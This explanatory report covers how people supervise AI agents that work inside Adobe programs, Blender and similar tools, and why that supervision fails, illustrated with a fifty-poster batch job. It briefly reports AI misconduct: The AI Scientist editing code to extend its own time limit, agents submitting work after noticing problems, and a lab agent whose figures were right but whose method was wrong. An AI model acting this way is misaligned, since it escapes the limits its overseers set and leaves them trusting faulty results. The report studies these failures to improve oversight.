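# Supervising AI agents that work across creative software: what the operator must know and how supervision fails

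## How AI agents work inside creative software, and where the operator comes in

An AI agent is a language model that plans a job and carries it out by calling software tools, adjusting to what each step returns. A language model is software that produces text, including commands for other programs, in response to a request. During 2026, these agents became available in Photoshop (images), Illustrator (vector drawings), InDesign (page layouts), Premiere (video) and Blender (3D scenes). In this report, the operator is the person who briefs the agent, watches it and is responsible for its work. Some AI companies instead use "operator" to mean a business that deploys a model.

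Supervising an agent differs from using the software. Someone who retouches a photograph by hand sees each change as she makes it, whereas an operator describes a result, waits, and receives files, sometimes dozens at a time. The operator still answers to the client for mistakes in those files, such as a wrong price. Psychologists studied people who oversee automatic systems for decades before language models existed, often in cockpits and control rooms. Two of their terms, automation complacency and automation bias, are now common in discussions of AI agents.

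### One job, fifty files

When Adobe (2026) extended its agent to its desktop programs in June, it gave "generating 50 versioned files from a spreadsheet" as one example of a job for Illustrator. In a more detailed version of that job, suppose a chain of fifty bakeries wants a poster for each shop. The designer's master artwork consists of a layered Photoshop image of a loaf on a plain background and an InDesign page with the logo and empty frames for the town, the opening date and the price. She also has a spreadsheet with one row per shop, including a column for the format, because some shops hang landscape posters. She needs fifty PDF files for the printer.

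The agent starts from the brief, which is everything the operator gives it before work begins: the goal, the constraints, the source files and any reference material. The language model receives this as input, together with a description of each tool it may call. From that it writes a plan, which for the posters might look like this:

1. Copy the master image and extend the background for the landscape format.
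2. Place the portrait or landscape image on a copy of the page, as the row requires.
3. Fill in the town, date and price from the row.
4. Export a PDF in the printer's colours and name it after the town.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all fifty rows, then check fonts and colours.

The model cannot edit a file directly. To fill in a town name, it produces a short structured request containing the name of a tool that sets text, the name of the frame, and the word "Leeds". The surrounding software passes the request to InDesign, which tries to make the change. The result may be a confirmation, an error message or a picture of the page. The software adds it to the model's input, and the model generates its next step from the whole input.

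When an agent "looks at" its work, it processes whatever the tool returned. If InDesign confirms a text change but returns no image, nothing in the model's input shows that, for example, "Newcastle upon Tyne" is too long for its frame and the last word is hidden.

After each result, the model may issue the next call, try another approach after an error, send the operator a question, or declare the job finished. The model usually decides when the job is finished, unless the product sets a limit on time or steps.

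An agent can carry out the same plan with many calls or with one. If it makes each change with its own call, one poster takes six calls (copy the page, place the picture, fill three frames, export) and the batch of fifty takes three hundred. If the model instead writes a short script that works through the spreadsheet, a single call produces all fifty posters. The files may be identical, but the operator has fewer chances to step in when the agent uses a script.

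### How a connector reaches into a file

A connector lets an agent read and change files in another program. Design programs have long offered scripting interfaces, which are sets of commands that let other software do what a user does with menus and mouse, such as hiding a layer, shifting a cut on a timeline or moving a point on a curve. A connector makes some of those commands available to the model as tools. Because the commands act on the program's own objects, the result is an ordinary working file that the designer can open and continue editing by hand. A Photoshop document keeps its layers, an Illustrator drawing keeps its curves, and a Premiere project keeps its sequence of clips. An image generator, by contrast, typically returns a flat picture.

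Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2024. It lets an AI application call another program's functions without a separate integration for each pair of programs. Blender's developers built their connector on MCP, so other language models can use it too, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026).

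Connectors differ in what they can change. Among those Anthropic released on 28 April 2026, the one for the music program Ableton bases Claude's answers on the official documentation, and the one for Splice searches a catalogue of sound samples. Neither is described as changing a user's project. The Affinity connector adjusts images in batches, renames layers and exports files. The Autodesk Fusion connector creates and modifies 3D models. The Blender connector gives Claude access to the program's Python interface, so Claude can write scripts that change many objects in a scene at once or add new tools to Blender's menus. The Resolume connectors control live visuals during a performance, so the audience would see a mistake as it happened.

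It also matters which company's agent plans the work. Deepa Subramaniam, who runs product marketing for Creative Cloud, Adobe's suite of design programs, described three routes to Hindustan Times' *Adobe turns to agentic AI and popular chatbots*. In the first, Adobe's own agent works inside Adobe's products. In the second, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude calls Adobe's tools through a connector, and "the assistant does the orchestrating". The newest, which Adobe has only previewed, is local MCP access, which will let an outside agent operate the programs on the user's own computer and change the working files there. Clubic's *Adobe ouvre enfin Photoshop et Premiere à ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) notes that Adobe has not yet explained whether the AI will process instructions locally or remotely, or which project data it will receive. These details matter when the files are confidential, as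 with an unreleased campaign.

### What is on offer

Adobe (2026) announced its creative agent on 15 April as Firefly AI Assistant, a chat window in its web studio Firefly that runs jobs across several Adobe programs. Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* gives 27 April as the public beta date. On 18 June the company put assistants based on the same agent into Premiere, Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign and the review tool Frame.io, with After Effects, its animation program, in private beta.

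The third step came at Adobe's MAX conference on 10 November. Adobe (2026), in *Adobe Firefly Expands as the AI Creative Studio*, introduced Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's plan before it starts. It also previewed always-on agents, which take over recurring work such as sorting incoming files and continue after the user has left. A companion release, Adobe (2026), *Adobe Transforms its Creative Cloud Tools into Agentic Workflows*, previewed local MCP access for Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects. InDesign is not included, so an outside agent working this way would have to lay out the bakery posters in Illustrator.

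| Product | Announced | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly AI Assistant | 15 April 2026 | Beta |
| Anthropic's creative connectors for Claude | 28 April 2026 | Released |
| Assistants in Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io | 18 June 2026 | Beta |
| Assistant in Photoshop | 18 June 2026 | Beta, in the Photoshop beta app |
| Assistant in After Effects | 18 June 2026 (private beta) | Beta |
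| Plan Mode in Firefly | 10 November 2026 | Beta |
| Always-on agents | 10 November 2026 | Preview |
| Local MCP access for outside agents | 10 November 2026 | Preview; private beta due early 2027 |

The date for Adobe's always-on agents is uncertain. *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will reach beta in early 2027, but *Adobe Brings ChatGPT and Other AI Agents Into Photoshop and Creative Cloud* (ChannelNews) reports that Adobe has announced no release date, and Adobe's own text gives none. Outside Adobe, the video editor DaVinci Resolve gained an AI assistant integration in early September, according to *Adobe MAX 2026* (No Film School, 2026).

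Almost everything public about how these products behave comes from the companies that sell them or from journalists at their demonstrations. Clubic reports that at one preview, an assistant in Premiere synchronized footage from three cameras with a separate sound recording. This shows that the assistant can do the job on prepared material, but an operator can't tell from it how often the assistant would make mistakes on her own material.

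### Where the operator can act

Adobe's announcements describe the user as "in the director's chair", but the phrase doesn't specify what she needs to know to direct an agent. She can change the outcome at five points, all of which occur in the bakery job.

The agent starts from a brief, which here consists of the master artwork, the spreadsheet and a few sentences telling it to make one PDF per row, use the printer's colours and leave the logo alone. Some of the brief may have been set before the job. Since November, users of Adobe's agent have been able to set formats, colours, brand guidelines, characters and products once and have the agent apply them to every project. Clubic describes a similar arrangement for teams, in which editors record their naming rules and the steps of their method in plain text files called skills and share them. An agent may therefore follow an instruction that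 the operator did not write and has not reread in months.

Plan review means reading, editing and approving the proposed steps before the agent begins. Engadget's *Adobe Firefly AI Assistant can now take on recurring tasks for you* describes a demonstration in which a user asked for help with footage as it came into a project. The assistant proposed to organise the raw files, apply LUTs (presets that convert a camera's colours), clean up the sound and make backups, and the user approved. The bakery designer, reading her five steps, might object to the first, extending the background, because a generative model would invent new picture around the loaf, and Firefly's automatic setting may choose that model for her. She can write "crop instead" before the agent makes any files. Plan Mode is optional, and the same menu lets the agent run without it. The trials discussed later test how much operators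 catch at this stage.

An approval prompt is narrower, a request for permission before a single action. Many agent products show one before a step that is hard to undo, such as overwriting the master file. In Adobe's own example of local access, the agent fetches a brief from Google Docs, does the work, and ends with such a step, sharing the result with colleagues in Slack. Whether a prompt appears there depends on the agent and its settings. The number of prompts also depends on how the agent works. If the product requires approval for every call, the designer gets three hundred prompts for three hundred small changes, but only one for the script that makes all fifty posters. That one is much harder to judge because the designer has to approve a page of code.

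Adobe promises in its April post that the user can step in at any point to refine outputs or redirect the work. If the designer notices at the sixth poster that a long town name has disappeared, she can stop the run and correct the frame, but she still has to deal with the five posters already exported. She can only step in if she is watching, and she may not be watching an always-on agent, which is meant to keep working in her absence. Creative Bloq gives the example of a restaurant owner who hands over menus, a web address and brand assets; the agent then drafts social media posts every week and submits them for approval. The owner acts at the start and the end, and sees little of what happens in between.

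If the operator watches the agent work, she watches its trace, the record it shows of its steps, reasons and screenshots. A line in the poster job might read "Row 17: town set to Leeds", with a small picture of the page beside it. The entries for tool calls are more reliable than the reasons, because they normally record a request that the software really sent and the reply it got. The language model writes the reasons, and it can describe its own work wrongly.

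The final check takes place once the fifty PDFs are in a folder, and the agent can help with it. Illustrator's assistant runs a preflight check, which flags missing fonts and colour mode errors before printing. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* also claims that the assistant "catches what's hard to catch manually", including drift from the brand's style, but offers no figures. A preflight check compares a file with technical requirements, so a poster can pass even if the spreadsheet lists the Leeds loaf at £4.30 when the shop sells it for £3.40. The wrong price is a silent defect, because the poster looks finished and no warning appears.

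### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well. Suppose the bakeries order new posters every month. In April the designer opens all fifty files and finds nothing wrong. In June she opens ten, and by September she only scrolls through the thumbnails. That month a sorting error shifts the price column by one row from row 31 onwards, and twenty posters go to the printer with another shop's price. Whether checking less is complacent depends on the risk. Opening ten files out of fifty could be sensible if errors were rare, easy to fix and likely to show up in any sample.

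Automation bias means acting on a system's output, or failing to act because the system gave no warning, instead of checking for oneself. Suppose the assistant reports that the headline typeface is missing and recommends a substitute. The designer has the brand sheet open, and it forbids substitutes, but she accepts the recommendation because the assistant made it. Errors of omission are harder to notice. For example, preflight reports no problems, so she sends off a proof that she would otherwise have read.

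The complacent designer checked too little, which one could measure by counting the files she opened. The biased designer had the information in front of her, or one click away, but relied on the machine's answer instead. She could do that on her first day, before any run of good results had made her less careful. Real cases often involve both, and researchers do not all draw the line between them in the same place.

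## What an operator has to know

Complacency and bias explain why an operator misses mistakes she would have found by checking properly, but sometimes she doesn't know enough to find them. Someone who has never sent work to a printer can study all fifty bakery posters and still miss that the picture stops exactly at the edge of the page, because she doesn't know that it should extend past the edge to allow for trimming. The older research on automatic systems also dealt with what a supervisor has to know.

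### Theories of supervision

The usual description of the supervisor's job comes from an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan, in *Automation*, argues that people and automatic machines do best in combination, usually with the human as supervisor. In the 1980s he divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which look like this in the poster job:

- **Plan:** decide what the posters need and which parts to leave to the agent.
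- **Instruct:** write the brief.
- **Monitor:** watch the work and make small corrections.
- **Intervene:** stop the run, then take over or start again with new instructions.
- **Learn:** note that long town names need a wider frame, and say so in next month's brief.

The supervisor monitors the agent from minute to minute. She intervenes perhaps a few times in a job, each time returning to her instructions. She uses what she learns to change the plan for the next job, so a designer who reuses April's brief unchanged in September gains nothing from the mistakes made in between.

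The essay lists six functions because Sheridan separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. An agent is easy to stop, but the problem is often hard to diagnose. Suppose poster 31 shows another shop's price. The client may have mistyped it, someone may have sorted one column of the spreadsheet without the others, or the agent's script may have skipped a blank row. If the client mistyped it, only that poster needs a new price. In the other two cases, the posters that follow are probably wrong too, and the designer can't tell which case she has until she compares several of them with the source. To do that, she needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. Sheridan expected such models to matter more as hand skills mattered less, but he called the art of finding out what model a person has "still very primitive".

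*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest. Mostly that means checking that the system works and taking over when it doesn't. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use. It also happens when something has already gone wrong, so operators need more skill than usual just when they have less. They also need to understand the process, and Bainbridge thought that people build up such understanding only by using it and seeing the results. Supervisors at the time had once run their plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would not have that experience.

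Checking an automatic system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem, which is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. To do that, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. And if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable.

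Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. In a mild version of this, the agent on the poster job finds that "Newcastle upon Tyne" is too long for its frame and shrinks the type until it fits. No text disappears and InDesign gives no warning, but one poster in fifty has a smaller headline than the rest. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The designer can come close to this by telling the agent to leave the type size alone and report any name that doesn't fit.

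The urgency in this account mostly doesn't apply to creative work, though live concert visuals are an exception. A pilot has to work out what is wrong while the aircraft is flying, but a designer usually has time to open a poster file and ask a colleague. She still needs to know what a correct result looks like as much as a pilot does. *Ironies of Automation* also bases its argument on other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment.

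*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents a model of how people keep track of a changing situation while they make decisions. Its three levels are noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next. Suppose the finished portrait posters are about 40 megabytes each and the landscape ones are 2. Anyone can notice the difference in the folder listing. To understand it, the designer has to know that InDesign normally keeps a link to each picture and a rough preview, and that a PDF made after the link has broken may contain only the preview. She can then predict that the landscape posters will print badly, and that next month's will too if the agent moves the picture folder again.

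Endsley named attention and working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once) as critical limits on this process. Experience eases these limits because people recognise familiar patterns with little effort. A designer with twenty minutes to check fifty files looks first where she expects trouble, so her knowledge also affects what she notices.

### From a goal to a finished file

The automatic systems in these theories mostly followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent also chooses how to do the job. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, therefore say that the user of an agent delegates discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow, along with the action. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what the user asks for and what the agent does.

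An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and the work can drift from the user's intention at either step. Suppose the brief asks for a poster for each shop, and one shop has two rows in the spreadsheet because it changed its opening date. If the agent plans one poster per row, the mistake lies between goal and plan. If it plans to use the newer row but its script reads the older one, the mistake lies between plan and execution. Passi and Singh give a real case from tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to carry out research projects. When experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to shorten the run. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail like this less often, but not to stop failing altogether.

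They argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** she understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
- **Control:** she can direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
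- **Intervention:** she can step in early enough to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work.

Intervention depends on the other three. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, the bakery designer could have every button she needs and still be unable to supervise the job.

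| Condition | What the designer needs for the fifty posters | How she can lack it and still seem to be supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows the printer's requirements, and knows that the agent may work from a text confirmation without an image of the page | She approves a plan that ends with "check fonts and colours" and assumes that this includes prices |
| Observation | She can see which spreadsheet row and which picture the agent used for each poster | The trace shows one script followed by fifty lines that read "exported" |
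| Control | She can lock the logo, keep the agent out of the master files and make it pause after the first landscape poster | The brief says to leave the logo alone, but the agent still has permission to change it |
| Intervention | She can stop the run, find every file made since the fault began and return to intact originals | She presses stop after the agent has already sent thirty posters to the printer |

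Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a similar list for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires that the people who oversee them be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The rule would not normally cover a poster job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) objects, much as Passi and Singh do, that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene but not that she will recognise when she should.

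### The fly laboratory

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the agent runs, monitoring while it runs, and auditing afterwards. In the poster job, the designer steers when she writes the brief, sets permissions and edits the plan. She monitors when she reads the trace and answers approval prompts, and she audits when she checks the fifty PDFs. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members build repeatable research tasks, give them to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and examine the outputs, traces and logs.

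One task used video of fruit flies near a small LED light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off, averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team went through the steps, it found that the agent had used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

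In creative work, the counterpart is a file that looks right but is built wrong. An agent can make a difficult town name fit by converting the text to an image. The PDF looks the same, but nobody can edit the date when the Leeds shop postpones its opening. The parallel is limited because a scientist needs a valid method to support her claim, while a client who only wants printed posters may not care how the designer made them.

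Auditing the steps also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a set of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh advise against relying on the agent's own explanation instead, because mistakes in it are often hard to detect.

Their example of monitoring comes from a second task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's movement as stance, with the leg on the ground, or swing, with the leg in the air. Ryo began by plotting the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't, something is wrong before the labelling begins. He also described an error that could leave such a plot looking plausible. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent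 moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, and the code runs without an error message. A similar error can occur between creative programs, because a Blender scene normally starts at frame 1 and an After Effects composition at frame 0.

Ryo knew which signs to look at because he knew how flies walk. A designer who knows posters can also choose which signs to check, such as the longest town name, the first landscape sheet, or the last row of the spreadsheet. But Ryo's laboratory doesn't monitor its agents while they work, and Passi and Singh make clear that he was explaining a way to check the analysis. They therefore have less evidence on monitoring than on auditing.

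The debate about steering was over how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs, although Ryo had expected the reverse. A designer wants the agent to succeed, so she has no reason to mind giving it the solution, but at some point spelling out every detail takes longer than making the posters.

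Passi and Singh think that builders and organisations should share this work with users. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, to explain what each setting does, and to choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. They say organisations that deploy agents should secure access to the records and give overseers the time, training and authority to halt a job. Without such support, users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A freelance designer has no employer to organise this support, so she has to include checking time in her price.

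The fieldwork documents such failures in one laboratory but does not measure how often they happen. The team also did not compare people who met all four conditions with people who lacked one. The claim that intervention depends on the other three is plausible and fits the cases, but the study did not test it.

### What to know in each program

Part of what an operator has to know in creative work is a manageable number of technical facts. Screens mix colours from red, green and blue light (RGB), while most presses use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK). A colour profile describes how a particular screen or printing process reproduces colour. Bleed is the strip of artwork, often 3 mm wide, that extends past the edge of the page so that a slightly misplaced cut leaves no white line. The printer, broadcaster or client sets exact values such as the bleed width. A destructive edit overwrites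 the original data, as when someone merges a retouched layer into the photograph beneath it.

| Program | What the operator must know | How an error looks | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | Resolution at the printed size, in pixels per inch (ppi) | A soft or blocky picture on paper | As "effective ppi" in InDesign's Links panel; a whole poster on a laptop can look sharp either way |
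| Photoshop | Colour profile: converting to a new profile preserves the look, while assigning one keeps the stored numbers and can change the look | The loaf turns greyer or redder | Beside the master image on the same screen |
| Photoshop | Which edits sit on their own layers and which are destructive | Nothing looks wrong | In the Layers panel, or when the client asks for a change |
| Illustrator | Colour mode, and whether the logo needs a spot colour (a premixed ink) | The logo prints in not quite the right colour | In the Separations Preview panel, or on a printed proof |
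| Illustrator | Whether line thickness changes when the artwork changes size | Outlines look spindly or heavy | In the smallest and largest versions |
| InDesign | Bleed, both in the document and in the export settings | A white sliver along the trimmed edge | In the page dimensions of the PDF, otherwise at the printer's |
| InDesign | Linked pictures and installed fonts | A rough picture, or a substitute typeface with different line breaks | In the Links and Preflight panels before export |
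| InDesign | Font licences | Nothing looks wrong | In the licence terms, otherwise in a complaint from the font's owner |
| Premiere | Frame rate of the footage and of the sequence | Movement stutters | In a slow camera pan at full speed; still frames look normal |
| Premiere | Loudness target; European broadcasters commonly ask for −23 LUFS, a measure of average loudness | The advertisement plays too loud or too quiet, or the broadcaster rejects it | On a loudness meter, over the whole programme |
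| Premiere | Where the linked footage is stored | A "media offline" frame replaces the shot | At that point in the timeline, after someone moves or renames the file |
| Blender | Which objects share the same underlying shape | A change to one chair alters every chair | Elsewhere in the scene, perhaps out of the camera's view |
| Blender | Which modifiers (adjustable effects on a shape) are still live | Nothing looks wrong | When someone wants to adjust an effect that the agent has made permanent |
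| Blender | Where the texture images are stored | Surfaces turn magenta | In the rendered view; the plain solid view hides it |

Few of these errors show in the thumbnails that a busy operator is likely to look at first. Automatic checks find some of them. InDesign's basic preflight profile reports missing links, missing fonts and text that overflows its frame, but it reports low-resolution images only if someone adds a rule. A person has to play the video to notice a stuttering camera pan, and read a font's licence to check what it allows.

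The operator's own instructions can cause problems too. If the designer tells the agent to crop the master picture for the landscape posters instead of extending the background, she lowers the print resolution. Suppose the picture is 4,961 by 7,016 pixels, which gives 300 pixels per inch on an upright A2 sheet. On a landscape sheet, the same 4,961 pixels have to cover 23.4 inches instead of 16.5, so the resolution drops to 212. That may be ample for a poster read from a few steps away, but some printers set a minimum. Because both versions look fine on her screen, the designer should ask the printer before she tells the agent to crop.

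None of this helps with a wrong price. For that she needs the bakery's own price list, and a reason to doubt the spreadsheet.

### Recognising a right file and making one

An operator could know all these facts without being able to retouch a photograph. A print buyer who checks bleed, colour and resolution for a living may never have drawn a curve in Illustrator, but is better prepared to find technical faults in fifty posters than a skilled illustrator who would send the printer an RGB file with no bleed. The illustrator is more likely to notice that the loaf looks like plastic.

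Understanding how a file is put together, including its links, layers, shared objects and export settings, takes more knowledge than recognising a right result but less than making it by hand. An operator with this understanding can trace a symptom to its cause and work out how far the fault extends. If the text frame on the shared master page is too narrow, all fifty posters have the problem, although only those with long town names show it. If the agent narrowed the frame on a single copy, she needs to repair only that file.

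Hand skill still matters when the agent can't repair a fault, or when explaining the repair would take longer than doing it. Working by hand may also be how people learn the other things an operator has to know. Bainbridge thought that people taught a process in the classroom, without practical exercises, would understand little of it and remember less. If the same holds for design software, someone who has never prepared a poster for print may not remember what can go wrong with one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, and the trials of remedies discussed later offer more direct evidence.

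### Does a creative director need to know the tools?

Adobe's *The age of creative agents* describes the user as a creative director who sets the vision, applies taste and makes the judgement calls, while the agent coordinates models, tools and production steps. In one example, a YouTube camera reviewer supplies a short description and a mood. The agent goes through hours of footage, proposes a story, suggests music and assembles a draft, and the reviewer shapes the final edit. Adobe also offers its tools inside chatbots to people who have "never opened one of our apps".

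Adobe concedes part of the theorists' point, saying that some work needs the user's direct touch. For large companies it divides the work differently, with marketers giving direction, creatives "own[ing] the craft", and agents doing the repetitive part, so someone who knows the craft is still involved. The two sides disagree most sharply about the person working alone who doesn't know the programs. Bainbridge would say that such a person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and Passi and Singh would say that she lacks the knowledge to intervene usefully.

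Adobe has a reasonable argument in that creative directors have always supervised people whose work they couldn't do themselves. But those people check their own work, and a retoucher who sees that a picture is too small for the poster will normally mention it. Whether an agent does so depends on its instructions and on what its tools return. Adobe could also reply that software can check measurable properties such as resolution, bleed and loudness, leaving the director free to look at the picture. Bainbridge herself wanted automatic alarms for rare faults, but she also asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. Someone also has to decide the resolution below which the alarm should sound, such as 200 or 300 pixels per inch.

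An operator needs taste to notice faults that no technical check will report, such as a clumsy crop or a headline with an unfortunate double meaning. Supervision theory is of little help here, because it deals with work such as running chemical plants, where taste doesn't matter. In design, the right result depends partly on what the client and the public like, and a person with a good eye and no software skills may judge that better than a production expert.

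The disagreement therefore depends on how many costly faults neither a person with a good eye nor an automatic check would catch. Examples include text turned into a picture, an unlicensed font and a price from the wrong row. Adobe gives no figures on how often users who don't know its programs miss such faults, and the fieldwork in *The Oversight Fallacy* involved scientists and flies rather than creative software.

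An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would give the same batch of agent-made files to three groups: art directors who rarely touch the software, production artists who use it daily, and small-business owners with neither background. Some files would contain planted faults, from ugly crops to missing bleed and wrong prices, and others would be clean, to measure false alarms. Half of each group would have an automatic preflight check. If Adobe is right, art directors with the check should catch about as many of the costly faults as production artists do. If the theorists are right, production artists should still catch more, mainly among faults the check doesn't cover.

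The researchers could then divide the business owners again, give some of them a checklist, and have the others make several posters by hand. This would test whether people need practice in making files to recognise a bad one. The experiment should run for weeks, because people who check carefully on the first day may not do so on the twentieth. Usage records can show whether experienced people get better results from agents, but records alone can't show how much of the difference comes from knowing the tools, because experienced people also choose different jobs.

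## Why a poor brief produces many wrong files

An operator who knows her programs well can still spoil a job with a poor brief, because the agent applies the brief, mistakes included, to every item in the batch. How many files she loses depends partly on how often the agent fails at single steps, but more on whether the faults share a cause and how long they go unnoticed.

### Errors in a long chain of steps

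If a job takes n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right finishes a twenty-step job without an error about 67% of the time. On the bakery job, with six calls per poster, a poster comes out right with probability 0.98⁶, or 89%, so the designer can expect about six bad posters in fifty. The chance that all three hundred calls succeed is roughly one in 430. To deliver a faultless batch 95% of the time, the agent would have to get 99.98% of its calls right.

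The formula assumes every error is final, but an agent can correct some of its own. If InDesign reports a missing font, for example, the agent can try again. An agent that repairs four errors in five cuts its error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%, and the twenty-step job then succeeds 92% of the time. An agent can only repair an error if the tools return some sign of it and the agent acts on that sign. In XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long desktop jobs, the agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Some noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

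An early error that the agent doesn't notice can do more damage than a late one. If the agent copies the wrong master image at step 1, it may carry out the other nineteen steps perfectly and still produce a wrong poster. One mistake can also cause another. If the agent misreads the sheet size as A3 instead of A2, it may choose smaller type to match, and the designer must then correct both.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up over many edits. They gave 19 language models real text documents from 52 fields, among them subtitles, recipes and textile patterns, and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse. In one case the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merged the files in a new session. A perfect model would have restored the original ledger. After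 ten round trips, or twenty edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50%.

These losses grew more slowly than the formula predicts. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the original after one round trip. If it had lost the same share on every trip, it would have scored 56 after ten, but it scored 71.5. One likely reason is that the damage was uneven. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code almost without loss, while most did much worse on earnings statements and sheet music. A short trial was a poor guide to a long job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but after twenty GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi 64.1.

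The models in the main experiment rewrote the whole document at every edit. A connector that fills one text frame in InDesign leaves the rest of the page alone, so the poster job is probably less exposed to this problem. However, when Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for handling files and running code, those models lost a further 6 points on average. The closest parallel in design work is probably an agent that repeatedly sends one picture through an image generator, which may redraw parts that nobody asked it to change.

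### Shared and independent faults

An independent fault affects only one file, as when the agent drops a digit from the Leeds price. A shared fault is a mistake in the brief or source material that affects every file in the batch. According to The Decoder's *Adobe adds AI agents to Photoshop, Premiere, and more Creative Cloud apps*, InDesign's assistant can update layouts to match a new brand PDF, so a designer who attaches last year's PDF by mistake may get last year's logo on every page.

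Suppose each of fifty posters has a 10% chance of a fault of its own, or instead that the brief has a 10% chance of a fault that spoils all fifty. Both cases average five spoiled posters, but the first usually spoils a few, while the second spoils either none or all of them.

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files on average | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that all fifty are right | 0.5% | 90% |
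| Chance that all fifty are wrong | Practically none | 10% |
| If the batch has a fault, chance that checking one file reveals it | About 10% | 100%, if the check is competent |
| The same, checking five files | About 41% | 100%, if the check is competent |

The designer nearly always gets some bad posters when faults are independent, usually between two and eight, but when a fault is shared, nine jobs in ten go well. She may then expect every job to go well.

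Spot checks therefore work well for shared faults but badly for isolated ones. If exactly one of fifty posters is wrong, opening five at random finds it 10% of the time, and she would have to open forty-five for a 90% chance. For isolated errors, a script that compares the text of every PDF with the client's own price list works better.

A check can catch a shared fault only if it compares the file with something the fault hasn't affected. If the spreadsheet contains last month's prices, every poster will match it, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Some faults affect only part of the batch. If twelve of the fifty posters are landscape and the brief describes that format wrongly, a poster picked at random has only a 24% chance of showing the mistake. The designer should check one poster of each kind, including the one with the longest town name.

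### Why approve one sample first

The agent makes fifty posters in ten minutes, and the designer needs two minutes to check each one. When the agent finishes, she has checked five, and the other forty-five will take her another hour and a half. At this pace, an always-on agent would make 300 files in an hour while she checked 30, leaving nine hours of checking. The usage records discussed later measure how far output exceeds review at real companies.

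When every file has the same fault from the start, the number of wrong files equals the production rate multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice, up to the size of the batch. If the designer opens the first poster as soon as it appears and spots the fault two minutes later, the agent has already made ten. If she goes to lunch before checking, it makes all fifty. A person laying out posters by hand, at fifteen minutes each, could miss the same mistake for an hour and make only four wrong posters.

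Stopping the agent after one finished poster cuts the production rate to zero while she checks. Whether the pause pays depends on four quantities. Let s be the probability that the brief contains a shared fault, d the probability that she notices it in the sample, L the cost of letting it through to the whole batch, and c the extra time that the sample takes. Approving a sample is worthwhile when

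s × d × L > c.

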